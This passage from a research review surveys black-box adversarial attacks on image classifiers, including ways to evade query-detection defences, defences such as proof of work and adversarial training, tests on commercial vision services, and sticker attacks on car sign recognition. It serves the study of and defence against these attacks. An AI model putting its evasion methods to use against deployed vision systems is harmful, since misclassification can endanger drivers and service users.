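An attacker who knows about the detector can alter each query before sending it, for example by rotating or brightening the image. The attacker hopes that the classifier will still give the same answer but the detector will no longer find a match. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding.

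Eight simple image alterations were tested on NES. Changing the brightness made the attack more effective than its usual random sampling, while adding noise made it fail completely. Every version still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. Larger alterations made the classifier's answers less precise and increased the number of queries the attack needed. An autoencoder trained to produce different-looking images with the same label worked better than the simple alterations, but the defence still detected the attack.

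Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that attackers can now evade stateful defences with methods such as OARS (Feng and colleagues, 2023). The detection rates above are therefore a poor guide to how these defences would perform against someone who has studied them, though a firewall may still detect a sudden burst of queries.

### Sending each image once

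An attacker with enough photographs can evade a detector that looks for series of near-duplicate queries without disguising the queries. SemiAdv, for example, queries up to 1,600 different photographs once each. The finished adversarial images don't reveal the attack either, because the attacker never has to send the originals they were made from.

The photographs have to differ from one another to avoid being flagged by Blacklight. Raj and colleagues took the ultrasound frames for their attack from only 64 videos, so Blacklight might flag many of the frames as too similar, although choosing them with k-Center would reduce the problem.

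*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a search attack can work with one query per image. The attack looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the target on most pictures. Since the pattern isn't specific to one picture, each query can test it on a new picture.

1. Draw a set of small random tiles from a normal distribution. For ImageNet, each tile has 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers.
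2. Repeat each tile across a whole image to make a candidate pattern within the perturbation limit.
3. Add each candidate to its own batch of new pictures, query each picture once, and average the loss.
4. Rank the tiles by their average loss and shift the distribution towards the best ones.
5. Return to step 1 with fresh pictures.

The method has to tolerate a lot of noise, because each tile is tried on different pictures and some are easier to misclassify. Using only the ranking of the tiles reduces the effect of unusually high or low losses. Willmott and colleagues also tested a version that queries each picture twice and estimates the gradient from the difference. The table gives untargeted success rates on ImageNet, using 40,000 pictures and a limit of 12.75 grey levels.

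| Target | One query per picture | Two queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

Blacklight could flag the two-query version because the second query in each pair is a near-copy of the first, but a detector that requires 50 similar queries would not.

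Both versions need the target's scores, and the untargeted attacks also used the correct label of every picture. The targeted attacks can use unlabelled pictures of anything, but they need far more queries. With one query per picture, the attack made ResNet-50 give one chosen label on 21% of pictures after 40 million queries. ImageNet supplied only about 14 million extra pictures, so either the attack reused some or the count is wrong. With two queries per picture, the attack succeeded 44% to 52% of the time on three labels after 4 million queries. The abstract gives a much higher rate for ImageNet, 66%, which is close to the paper's average on MNIST. Willmott and colleagues concede that so many queries would be impractical in a real attack.

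SemiAdv looks better at avoiding detection. On CIFAR-10, the one-query attack queried the target once for each of 50,000 pictures and fooled it on 74% of new ones. SemiAdv reached 84% with 1,600 queries, although the target returned only the winning class. The targets and limits differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 31-fold gap in queries.

### Giving less informative answers

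A rate limit slows every attacker who uses queries. At 100 queries a day from one account, SemiAdv would take 16 days to label 1,600 images, and the universal attack on ImageNet would take 400 days. More accounts shorten the wait proportionally.

The service could also round its scores or return only the winning class. Tests by Ilyas and colleagues showed that this greatly weakens search attacks, but SemiAdv is unaffected because it never uses the scores. It is also unaffected by defences that distort the scores without changing the winning class, one of several kinds that Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) review in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*.

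Another kind of defence examines the distribution of a user's queries. PRADA, for instance, assumes that distances between an honest user's queries follow a normal distribution. Attackers who generate synthetic images from real ones, as Papernot and colleagues did, tend to send images that are unusually close together. Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* that this does not hold for an attacker who uses MixMatch, the semi-supervised method behind SemiAdv, and sends only natural photographs.

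Some defences return wrong answers for images that look unlike the target's training data. They should work best against an attacker whose images match that data poorly. SemiAdv's images came from the same collection as the target's, so such a defence would be unlikely to treat them differently.

The owner could instead embed a watermark, a hidden pattern in the target's behaviour, and look for it in suspected copies. This does not help if the attacker keeps the substitute private and only uses it to make adversarial images, because the owner then has no copy to examine.

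### Making each query cost computation

The defence proposed by Dziedzic and colleagues makes users solve a puzzle before they can read the target's answers. The server sends a random string, and the user must find a suffix that makes the hash of the combined string start with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, or about a thousand for ten zeros and a million for twenty. The server can check the solution by computing one hash.

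The puzzle gets harder as a user learns more about the target. To estimate how much a query reveals, the owner splits the training data among many models, called teachers, and lets them vote on the label. A query costs little if the teachers agree. The calculation uses the probability that random noise in the vote would change the winner:

q = ½ · Σ erfc( (n* − nᵢ) / 2σ )

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for another class, and the sum runs over all the other classes. σ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a function that falls quickly from 1 towards zero as its input rises from zero. With 50 teachers and σ at 2, a vote of 40 to 10 gives a probability of practically zero, while 26 to 24 gives 0.24.

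The server adds up each user's costs and compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed for the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Sender | Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 66.0% |
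| MixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 92.2% |
| Knockoff | CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.2% |
| DataFree | Synthetic | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 88.0% |

The puzzles made Knockoff, which sends photographs from a different dataset, take about 160 times as long. The MixMatch attacker needed only 24% more time, almost the same increase as for an honest user (23%), and finished in under three minutes. This is expected because the MixMatch attacker picks pictures at random from the same source as the honest user, and it never sends its other 8,000 photographs to the server.

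The experiment resembles SemiAdv's conditions because the attacker has no images from the target's training set. It suggests that proof of work would barely slow SemiAdv. Dziedzic and colleagues note that an attacker may not be able to collect unlabelled images that match the target's data so well. An attacker with poorly matched images would probably face harder puzzles, but the total computation for 1,600 queries might still be manageable.

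### Hiding which model answers

Some services run several classifiers and let the user specify a minimum accuracy and a maximum delay. The server then picks any model that meets both requirements, so an attacker may receive labels from several models. Sanyal and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who used MixMatch, had 4,000 queries, saw only the top predicted class, and tried to copy one of the 12 available models. The table gives the copy's fidelity to the intended target for a small, a medium and a large model trained on CIFAR-10.

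| Condition | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target answers every query | 64.6% | 78.5% | 87.1% |
| The server chooses among the models | 56.5% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| The attacker first measures the models | 64.2% | 78.0% | 87.1% |
| The server adds moderate noise | 60.9% | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| The server adds strong noise | 58.7% | 73.2% | 86.7% |

Mixing the models lowered the attacker's score by 7 to 8 points. But the attacker could regain nearly all of the loss by using 411 queries to find each model's accuracy and delay by binary search, then requesting exactly the values that select the target. The proposed defence adds random noise to every user's requested accuracy and delay, so that the request no longer reliably selects one model.

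The noise gives little protection at a level that honest users would accept. For the medium model, Sanyal and colleagues recommend moderate noise because at least 80% of requests still get a model that meets their specifications, but this noise lowers fidelity by only 1 point. The reductions reported in the abstract, up to 4.8 points in fidelity and 9.8 in accuracy, come from strong noise. The large model hardly benefits at either level, because the server tends to replace it with other accurate models, whose labels are nearly as good for training.

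Sanyal and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the medium model. Its copy classified 89.0% of test images correctly but agreed with the target on only 78.5%, so it evidently classified many images correctly that the target got wrong. This fits Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker with suitable images uses the target mostly as a source of labels.

### Inspecting a single image

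A defence that examines each image separately can also catch images made without queries. Panebianco and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise adversarial images from their DCT frequencies. They tested targeted search attacks that make an image classifier label a cat as a dog, with changes to the image limited to 25.5 grey levels.

The detector had an AUC of 0.96 for Square Attack, which overlays large coloured squares. (The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For the low-frequency attack by Guo and colleagues, the AUC was 0.73, and the detector found 47% of the adversarial images without any false alarms. The AUC for the pixel version of that attack was 0.63, so searching only low frequencies can save queries but also makes the adversarial images easier to detect.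 Panebianco and colleagues' own attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its gradient estimates, and the detector did no better than guessing on it, with an AUC of 0.50.

Ordinary JPEG compression was surprisingly effective. After compression, only 1% to 2% of images from either version of Guo and colleagues' attack kept their confidence score to within 0.05, compared with 15% for Square Attack and 19% for ECLIPSE. These attacks may be fragile because they stop soon after the target's prediction changes, which leaves no margin for later damage. PGD on a substitute usually runs for a fixed number of steps, so its images might survive compression better, but the experiment did not test this.

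### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so it can work against attackers who send no suspicious queries, or none at all. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and δ for a perturbation within the limit ε. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most increases the loss on each training image. The outer problem is to find weights that keep even this worst-case loss low. In practice, training repeats three steps:

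1. Take a batch of labelled images and run PGD on each one, using the current weights.
2. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
3. Take the next batch and run PGD again, because the old perturbations no longer fit the new weights.

With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight backward passes instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing.

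Hardening works well against images made on an ordinarily trained substitute when the perturbation is small. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, such images barely lowered the hardened network's accuracy. Images made on a SemiAdv substitute with ordinary training would probably also have little effect. The attacker could also harden the substitute, since images made on an independently hardened copy lowered accuracy far more in the same experiment. But adversarial training is difficult with only a few hundred labels, and no experiment has shown how well it would work for SemiAdv's substitute.

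In their no-box experiments, Li and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet with larger perturbations. Their images lowered its accuracy to 39.2%, compared with 54.1% for images made using an ordinary classifier trained on the same few pictures. They conclude that the usual form of adversarial training is not secure against their attack.

Li and colleagues do not give the hardened network's accuracy on unaltered images, so the total damage is unknown. Attacks using the two kinds of substitute left an ordinary ResNet-152 with accuracies of 34.7% and 83.8%, a gap of 49 points. On the hardened network the gap was 15 points, which suggests that hardening removed much of the attack's advantage. The perturbation limit in the main experiments was 25.5 grey levels, and if they used it here too, it was probably several times the limit used in training. They suggest adding their own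 adversarial images to the training set, which might help, but the defence would then depend on knowing the attack.

Hardening also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The ImageNet networks that Awad and colleagues hardened often misclassified such images, and still resisted only small perturbations.

### Training against likely substitutes

Standard adversarial training prepares the classifier for attacks on its own weights, which a black-box attacker cannot see. If the main threat is transfer, the defender can instead train on adversarial images made on other models. Chen and colleagues describe an early version of this, ensemble adversarial training, and propose using it for images that arrive without preceding queries, alongside their detector for search attacks. Li, Shan and colleagues suggest the same combination for Blacklight.

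*PubDef* (2024) applies this idea to models that anyone can download. The defender attacks a selection of these models and trains the target to classify the resulting images correctly. This makes sense because an attacker who cannot query the target is likely to start from the same public models.

How well the training works depends on how closely the defender's selected models resemble the attacker's model. dSVA uses the public networks DINO and MAE, so a defender could include both. A SemiAdv substitute is private and is trained on the target's outputs, but the defender could still imitate it by labelling a few images with the target and running SemiAdv's training in-house. This extension of the method is a suggestion without experimental support.

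### Unlabelled images for the defender

Unlabelled photographs are just as easy for defenders to collect. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and, independently, Uesato and colleagues showed that adding such images to adversarial training makes the classifier more robust. The simplest way to do this uses pseudo-labels, which are labels guessed by a model:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
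2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets, treating the guesses as if they were correct.

This works because a robust classifier has to give the right answer for an image and keep giving it when the image changes slightly. The first requires a correct label, but the second can be learned from any relevant image. If a photograph of a truck carries the pseudo-label "car", training on it teaches the classifier the wrong class, but also teaches it to keep its answer when faint noise is added. The wrong labels do some harm, so the first classifier needs to be reasonably accurate and the images reasonably similar to the target's usual inputs.

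SemiAdv and pseudo-labelling both spread a small amount of label information over a large set of photographs. The defender has an advantage over the attacker because they already have the labelled training set and can run their own classifier on a million photographs without paying for queries or setting off a detector. But hardening still takes a lot of computing and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. More data reduces the loss of accuracy but may not eliminate it.

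### Which defence affects which attack

The table matches the defences to the three ways of using unlabelled images. Where no experiment has tested a combination, the entry is a judgement based on how the two methods work.

| Defence | Narrowing a search | Training a substitute from few labels | Attacking without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate detection | Strong until the attacker adapts | Little effect if the images differ | None |
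| Returning only the winning class | Many more queries needed | None on SemiAdv | None |
| Proof of work | Untested | Weak if the images match the target's data | None |
| Adversarial training | Larger perturbations needed | Probably strong at small limits | Partial, and weak at large limits |
| Training against public models | Little, since the search adapts to the target | Depends on how similar the substitute is | Strongest if the attacker uses a similar model |

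Attacks that train a substitute model from few labels are the hardest to stop by monitoring alone. Their queries look like ordinary traffic, and there are too few of them for rate limits or puzzles to help much. A defender who expects such attacks has to make the classifier itself harder to fool and accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

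## Evidence from commercial image-recognition services

Most of the targets so far have been networks that researchers ran on their own machines. Commercial services are usually harder to attack, and it can be hard to tell whether an attack on one has worked.

### What changes on a live service

- **Labels.** The service may have thousands of labels, doesn't publish the list, and returns several at once. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, show a photograph for which Amazon's service answered "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in that order of confidence. All three are reasonable, so pushing "Baseball" down a place achieves nothing.
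- **Image files.** The attacker sends a file, often a JPEG, which discards fine detail. The service then resizes the picture to dimensions the attacker doesn't know.
- **Price and speed.** Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, list prices from 0.30 to 1.50 dollars per 1,000 queries. An answer typically takes between half a second and two seconds, and the service may limit how many queries it accepts.
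- **Updates.** The owner can retrain the classifier without telling anyone. Amazon says that its service keeps learning from new data, so a success rate measured in one year may not hold in the next.

### Demonstrations on Google Cloud Vision

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%. The service only gives scores for the labels it returns, so an attacker who starts from the skiers has no "dog" score to improve. The team instead started from a photograph of a dog and gradually altered it to look like the skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The perturbation limit was 25.5 grey levels, twice the limit in their local tests. They show one picture and give no success rate or query count for the service. The same method succeeded on 93.6% of images on a neural network they ran themselves.

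Guo and colleagues also demonstrated their search attack on Google's service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports an attack on the same service that needed about 500 queries, with help from substitute models. In *PuriDefense* (2024), the Boundary attack removed "dog" from the top five labels of one example image with an almost invisible change. These tests show that a search attack can succeed on a real service, but tests on single images give little evidence of how often it does.

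### Four services and 36,000 images

Mao and colleagues measured how often adversarial images transfer to services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They trained substitute models on ten ImageNet classes, without using the services' outputs, and combined them with nine attack algorithms in 180 settings. Each setting produced adversarial versions of the same 200 photographs, for a total of 36,000 images.

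To decide what counted as a wrong answer, the researchers read each service's responses to ordinary photographs and listed the acceptable labels for every class. An attack succeeded if the service returned no acceptable label above a confidence threshold (50% for Google and Amazon, 10% for the other two). They also counted how often the service returned the same wrong label as the substitute model, which is a loose test of targeted transfer because the service may also return the correct label. The averages below are for ResNet substitutes.

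| Service | Wrong answer, average attack | Wrong answer, random noise | Substitute's wrong label returned, average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

The noise column shows that random noise beat the average attack by 9 to 19 points, while FGSM, one of the two best algorithms, beat the average by about 7. Mao and colleagues made the noise without gradients, by moving every pixel value up or down at random by 25.5 grey levels. They tried up to 1,000 such patterns on each picture until one fooled the substitute model.

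They attribute this to the L2 norm, which is as large as the limit allows when every value moves by the maximum. Across their experiments, the correlation between the L2 norm and the rate of wrong answers was above 0.8. At a limit this large, much of an untargeted attack's success may come from simply degrading the picture. The drawn circles suggested the same about attacks on local networks. The rates also include any photographs that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

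Mao and colleagues compared their results with conclusions from earlier laboratory work:

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | The substitute's wrong label came back for 3% to 10% of images |
| FGSM transfers better than PGD | Confirmed |
| Simpler substitutes work better | ResNet depth made no difference on objects, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 points |
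| VGG networks make the best substitutes | No architecture was consistently best |
| A wider gap in raw scores between the wrong class and the runner-up helps | Only a wider gap in probabilities helped reliably |

The third row does not clearly refute Demontis and colleagues, because they measured complexity by how much the loss varies with the training data, while Mao and colleagues counted layers. FGSM's advantage may also come partly from larger perturbations, since it changes nearly every value by the full limit and PGD often doesn't.

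The choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in untargeted success, and the attack algorithm another 24%. Pre-training the substitute and changing its training data explained about 1%. Pre-training made the substitutes roughly 5% more accurate, but it lowered untargeted success by 1.8 points and raised the rate at which the services returned the substitute's label by 2.0 points. This is discouraging for an attacker who hopes to use unlabelled images to train a better substitute. However, the experiment did not test substitutes trained to copy a service, because these substitutes learned from ImageNet's labels rather than the services' answers.

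Earlier studies report much higher success rates. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) claims rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports rates approaching 100% for attacks on commercial image detectors. Mao and colleagues' averages are lower partly because they include weak algorithms. Different definitions of success could explain more of the gap, since changing the top label is much easier than removing every acceptable label.

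### Why local tests overstate success

In *Distributed Black-box Attack*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) identify three mistakes in earlier tests of search attacks. Some researchers add the perturbation after a real service would have decoded the file, so the perturbation is never compressed. Some add it after resizing, which assumes that the attacker knows the network's input size and leaves fewer values to search. Others send pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a real service would reject.

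Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can be enough to disable a search that relies on small changes to an image. ZOO changes a value by 0.0001 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is 0.026 of a grey level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so the change disappears and both queries contain the same picture. The random noise that Ilyas and colleagues used on ImageNet has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a level. After rounding, it would change only about 5% of the values in an ordinary photograph. An attacker can make larger changes, but the gradient estimate then becomes less accurate.

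Wu and colleagues report significantly lower success rates when they avoid these mistakes, and they repeat the warning in a 2025 workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*. They built their own cloud service for their benchmark, which runs three standard ImageNet networks. The service reproduces the file handling and delays of a commercial service but not its classifier or labels.

The researchers also measured how long commercial services take to answer, and whether sending several queries at once is faster. The table gives the average time per query.

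| Queries sent at once | Google Cloud Vision | Imagga |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 447 ms | 1,688 ms |
| 2 | 177 ms | 1,166 ms |
| 10 | 68 ms | 1,078 ms |
| 20 | 56 ms | 1,099 ms |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the average time per query falls as an attacker sends more queries at once. This was true of Google's service, but Imagga's hardly improved beyond two simultaneous queries. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, parallel queries made attacks about five times faster.

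The hard-label attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses 2.7 million queries, which would take two weeks at Google's speed for single queries. SemiAdv's 1,600 queries would take 12 minutes, or 90 seconds in groups of 20, provided the service accepted them at that rate. SemiAdv can send its queries in any order because it chooses them all in advance, whereas a search-based attack has to wait for some answers before choosing its next query. SemiAdv's queries are also ordinary photographs, which lose little when compressed, but the finished adversarial image still has to fool the classifier after compression.

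### Compression and human eyes

Panebianco and colleagues tested the effect of JPEG compression with 150 images per attack, although their target was a ResNet-152 on their own machine rather than a commercial service. They conclude that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases after compression, but this counts every image whose score for the attacker's chosen class fell by less than 0.3. The score stayed almost unchanged for 19% of images. ECLIPSE stops once the score passes 0.5, so an image's score could fall to little more than 0.2 and still count as a success, even if the image no longer fooled the target.

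In a survey, 127 people rated how altered each picture looked, from "not altered" to "very much visible". All the attacks had the same L-infinity limit of 12.75 grey levels. The low-frequency attack by Guo and colleagues had 82% of its ratings in the two lowest categories, compared with 63% for ECLIPSE, 27% for the pixel version of Guo and colleagues' attack and 9% for Square Attack. An L-infinity limit is therefore a poor guide to whether people will notice a perturbation.

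The participants were probably mostly students, and the survey told them to look for alterations, so a casual viewer might notice less. Some also rated unaltered photographs as altered.

The least visible attack was also the most fragile under compression. ECLIPSE was a better compromise between visibility and resistance to compression, but needed a median of 8,125 queries per image. This study did not include perturbations built from weighted sums of photographs, which may be similarly smooth and therefore harder to see but easier for compression to destroy.

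### Copying a service with self-supervised pre-training

The 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct test of whether unlabelled images help to copy a commercial classifier. The method has four steps:

1. Collect images that fit the service's public description.
2. Pre-train a ResNet-50 on all of them by self-supervised learning.
3. Add a layer that predicts the service's classes, and query the images about which the network is least certain, measured by entropy.
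4. Train on all the answers so far, starting again from the pre-trained weights. Return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, was the best pre-training method on most of the services. The two Clarifai services were ready-made classifiers with unknown training data. Zhao and colleagues created the other two by uploading standard datasets to Microsoft Azure, which trained and hosted the models. The baseline in the table queries random images and apparently uses no pre-training.

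| Service | Classes | Queries | Cost | Fidelity, baseline | Fidelity, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, images unsafe for work | 2 | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Clarifai, content moderation | 5 | 960 | $1.15 | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Azure, flowers | 17 | 1,500 | $3.00 | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Azure, traffic signs | 43 | 4,000 | $8.00 | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Fidelity on the first service reached 95.1% with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. That is a good copy, but the task has only two classes. The traffic-sign copy agreed with its target less than half the time, even though the attacker used the same images on which Azure had trained the target.

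The baseline is suspiciously weak. On the two-class service, it did no better than chance after 1,080 answers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 47% fidelity with 4,000 queries, while ordinary training in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment reached 87% with the same number. The targets were different, but a 40-point gap suggests that Zhao and colleagues' training set-up was poor, which would exaggerate the benefit of pre-training. The two fidelity columns also differ in how the attacker chose the queries, so the gain does not come from the unlabelled images alone.

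Their best CIFAR-10 copy reached 80%, compared with 94% for MixMatch at the same number of queries. They did not test MixMatch themselves.

Zhao and colleagues used FGSM to measure how well adversarial images transferred, but only on local targets. The table shows results for MoCo, another contrastive method, after 2,000 queries. The attacker had the target's own training images for CIFAR-10, and for STL-10 a separate unlabelled set that Zhao and colleagues describe as showing other kinds of object.

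| Target | Fidelity | Success, ε = 0.03 | Success, ε = 0.06 | Success, ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| STL-10 | 74.5% | 12.1% | 32.8% | 68.0% |

The two copies had almost the same fidelity, but at the smallest limit the attack succeeded nearly four times as often on CIFAR-10. The datasets and targets also differ, so the source of the attacker's images may not be the only cause. But someone attacking a real service is more likely to be in the position of the STL-10 attacker. We therefore can't infer from the fidelity scores on Azure and Clarifai how often adversarial images made on copies of those services would have fooled the services themselves.

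### Which methods have met a live service

| Use of unlabelled images | Live services tested | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Search within the span of photographs | None | – |
| SemiAdv | None | – |
| dSVA | None | – |
| Substitute trained with MixMatch | Amazon, Microsoft | Fidelity and, on Amazon's service, adversarial fidelity |
| Self-supervised pre-training with chosen queries | Azure, Clarifai | Fidelity |
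| Autoencoders trained on a few images | Clarifai | Accuracy under attack, apparently with labelled images |
| AnyAttack | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, with networks trained on captions and labels |

Unlabelled images can help an attacker copy a commercial service's ordinary answers, but the improvement is large on some services and small on others. None of these tests isolates the effect of unlabelled images on how often an attack fools the service. AnyAttack comes closest, but its strongest version also relied on labels. Its tests on two vision-language models are the only ones here on the kind of general system that now does much image recognition.

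For the missing experiment, a researcher could train one substitute on the queried images alone and another on those images plus unlabelled ones. The researcher would then send the service adversarial images made with each substitute, along with images altered by random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes. At Clarifai's price, 1,600 training queries and 1,000 test images of each of the three kinds would cost less than six dollars.

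## What the attacks mean for robots and vehicles

Fan and colleagues present SemiAdv as a contribution to robot security, and cite neural networks that help robots navigate indoors and recognise rooms. Their experiments use only the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, and don't include a camera or a machine that acts on the classifier's output.

### What an attacker needs

To make a robot or vehicle do the wrong thing, an attacker needs:

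1. images of the kind that the machine's camera sees
2. answers from the machine's model, or a similar model to attack in its place
3. a way to put the altered image before the model, either by changing the camera's data or by placing a physical object in view
4. an effect that lasts while distance, angle and lighting change from frame to frame
5. an error that changes what the machine does

Unlabelled images help with the first two. Photographs of streets and kitchens are easy to collect, and SemiAdv and dSVA show how such images can reduce or replace queries, at least against ordinary classifiers.

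An attacker who can change the camera's data has already broken into the machine, and may have simpler ways to cause harm, such as replacing the whole picture or sending commands to the motors. An attacker who uses a physical object doesn't need to break in, but controls only the object's surface. SemiAdv changes pixels all over the image, including the background, while a road sign that fills 60 by 60 pixels of a 640 by 480 frame covers only 1.2% of it.

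Footage from many distances and angles can help an attacker prepare a perturbation for changing views, but the perturbation must still work after it is printed and captured by a real camera. Whether the resulting error matters depends on the rest of the machine, which may combine several frames, use other sensors or refer the decision to a person.

### The iCub humanoid

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues attacked the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid research robot. The iCub crops an object out of the camera picture and passes the crop through a network trained on ImageNet. That network produces 4,096 features, which a small separate classifier turns into a label. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain the network, so when a person teaches it a new object, only the small classifier changes.

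The attack was white-box. It lowered the score of the true class relative to the best other class, within an L2 limit. If z stands for the features and f for a class score, the gradient has two parts:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂z) · (∂z/∂x)

The second part depends only on the ImageNet network, so anyone with a copy of that network can compute it for any photograph. With a linear classifier, the first part is a list of 4,096 weights per class. An attacker who could read the raw scores could solve for the weights and the constant exactly with only 4,097 suitable unlabelled images. Melis and colleagues did not try this, because they gave the attacker the whole system.

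One study tested attacks on photographs of 28 household objects taken by a robot. Accuracy fell as the perturbation limit rose. To explain this, the study compared random and adversarial perturbations with the same L2 norm of 10. The random ones moved the features by an average of 0.022 and the adversarial ones by 2.386, about 108 times as far.

As a defence, Melis and colleagues let the classifier reject an image when no class had a positive score, so that the robot could ask a person instead. Accuracy then fell more slowly, and with small perturbations it even rose, probably because the altered images landed far from all the training examples and were easy to reject. Larger perturbations moved the images' features among those of another class, where the defence could not detect them. Retraining the small classifier cannot fix this, because the weakness lies in the shared network.

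Melis and colleagues also restricted one perturbation to the label of a detergent bottle, to imitate a sticker, but they did not print it. The experiment shows that a robot's vision software can be fooled, but it did not test a printed object, a changing view or the robot's response.

### Perturbations that survive a change of view

An ordinary perturbation fits one exact arrangement of pixels, so moving the camera may spoil it. Athalye and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), dealt with this by optimising over many views at once. They called the method expectation over transformation. For a chosen wrong class c, it looks for the δ that maximises

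average over t of log F_c( t(x + δ) )

where F_c is the classifier's probability for class c and t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a shift or a change of lighting. Each step of the attack draws several such changes, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. For a solid object, t includes the whole process of rendering it from a given angle, and δ becomes a pattern painted on its surface.

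The researchers used this method to make 3D-printed objects. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the best known, a turtle that the classifier classified as a rifle from most angles. If the attacker has to compute the gradients on a substitute model, the pattern must work on a different model as well as from different views. Fan and colleagues tested SemiAdv only for the change of model.

### Traffic signs and real cars

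*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that printed signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. A broader test had much less success. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four recent car models from popular US brands. (The two studies are not directly comparable. The earlier one attacked a system's classification of signs, while Wang and colleagues tested stickers meant to hide a sign altogether.)

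The researchers made the stickers using two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitutes, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and each of the others recognised only one, which gave five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two substitutes, there were 30 set-ups, and the researchers drove past the sign three times in each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it.

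Only two of the 30 set-ups worked, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, but those two worked every time. The table also shows the attacks' results on six public models, first by the usual measure, which averages over video frames, and then with an adjustment for memory.

| Attack | Transfer rate in its own paper | Set-ups that worked on cars | Public models, average over frames | Public models, with memory |
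|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked on a car. None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. In white-box tests, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better, so faulty copies probably don't explain the failures.

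Wang and colleagues found another possible reason when they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because one brief detection is enough to store the sign. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once.

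Suppose the approach is divided into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

With five stretches and an 80% chance in each, hiding works in all five 33% of the time, and a false sign works in at least one 99.97% of the time. This can reverse a comparison between attacks. On the public models, SIB's hiding attack looked better than its false-sign attack by the usual measure, but after the adjustment hiding had a success rate of 12.4%, compared with 64.2% for the false sign.

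Memory alone cannot explain the results on the cars, because the one car without memory was never fooled and the car that was fooled had memory. The formulas also assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. On the cars, each set-up worked either all three times or never, which suggests that the outcome depended mainly on the match between sticker and car. If the stretches tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying the probabilities makes hiding look harder than it is.

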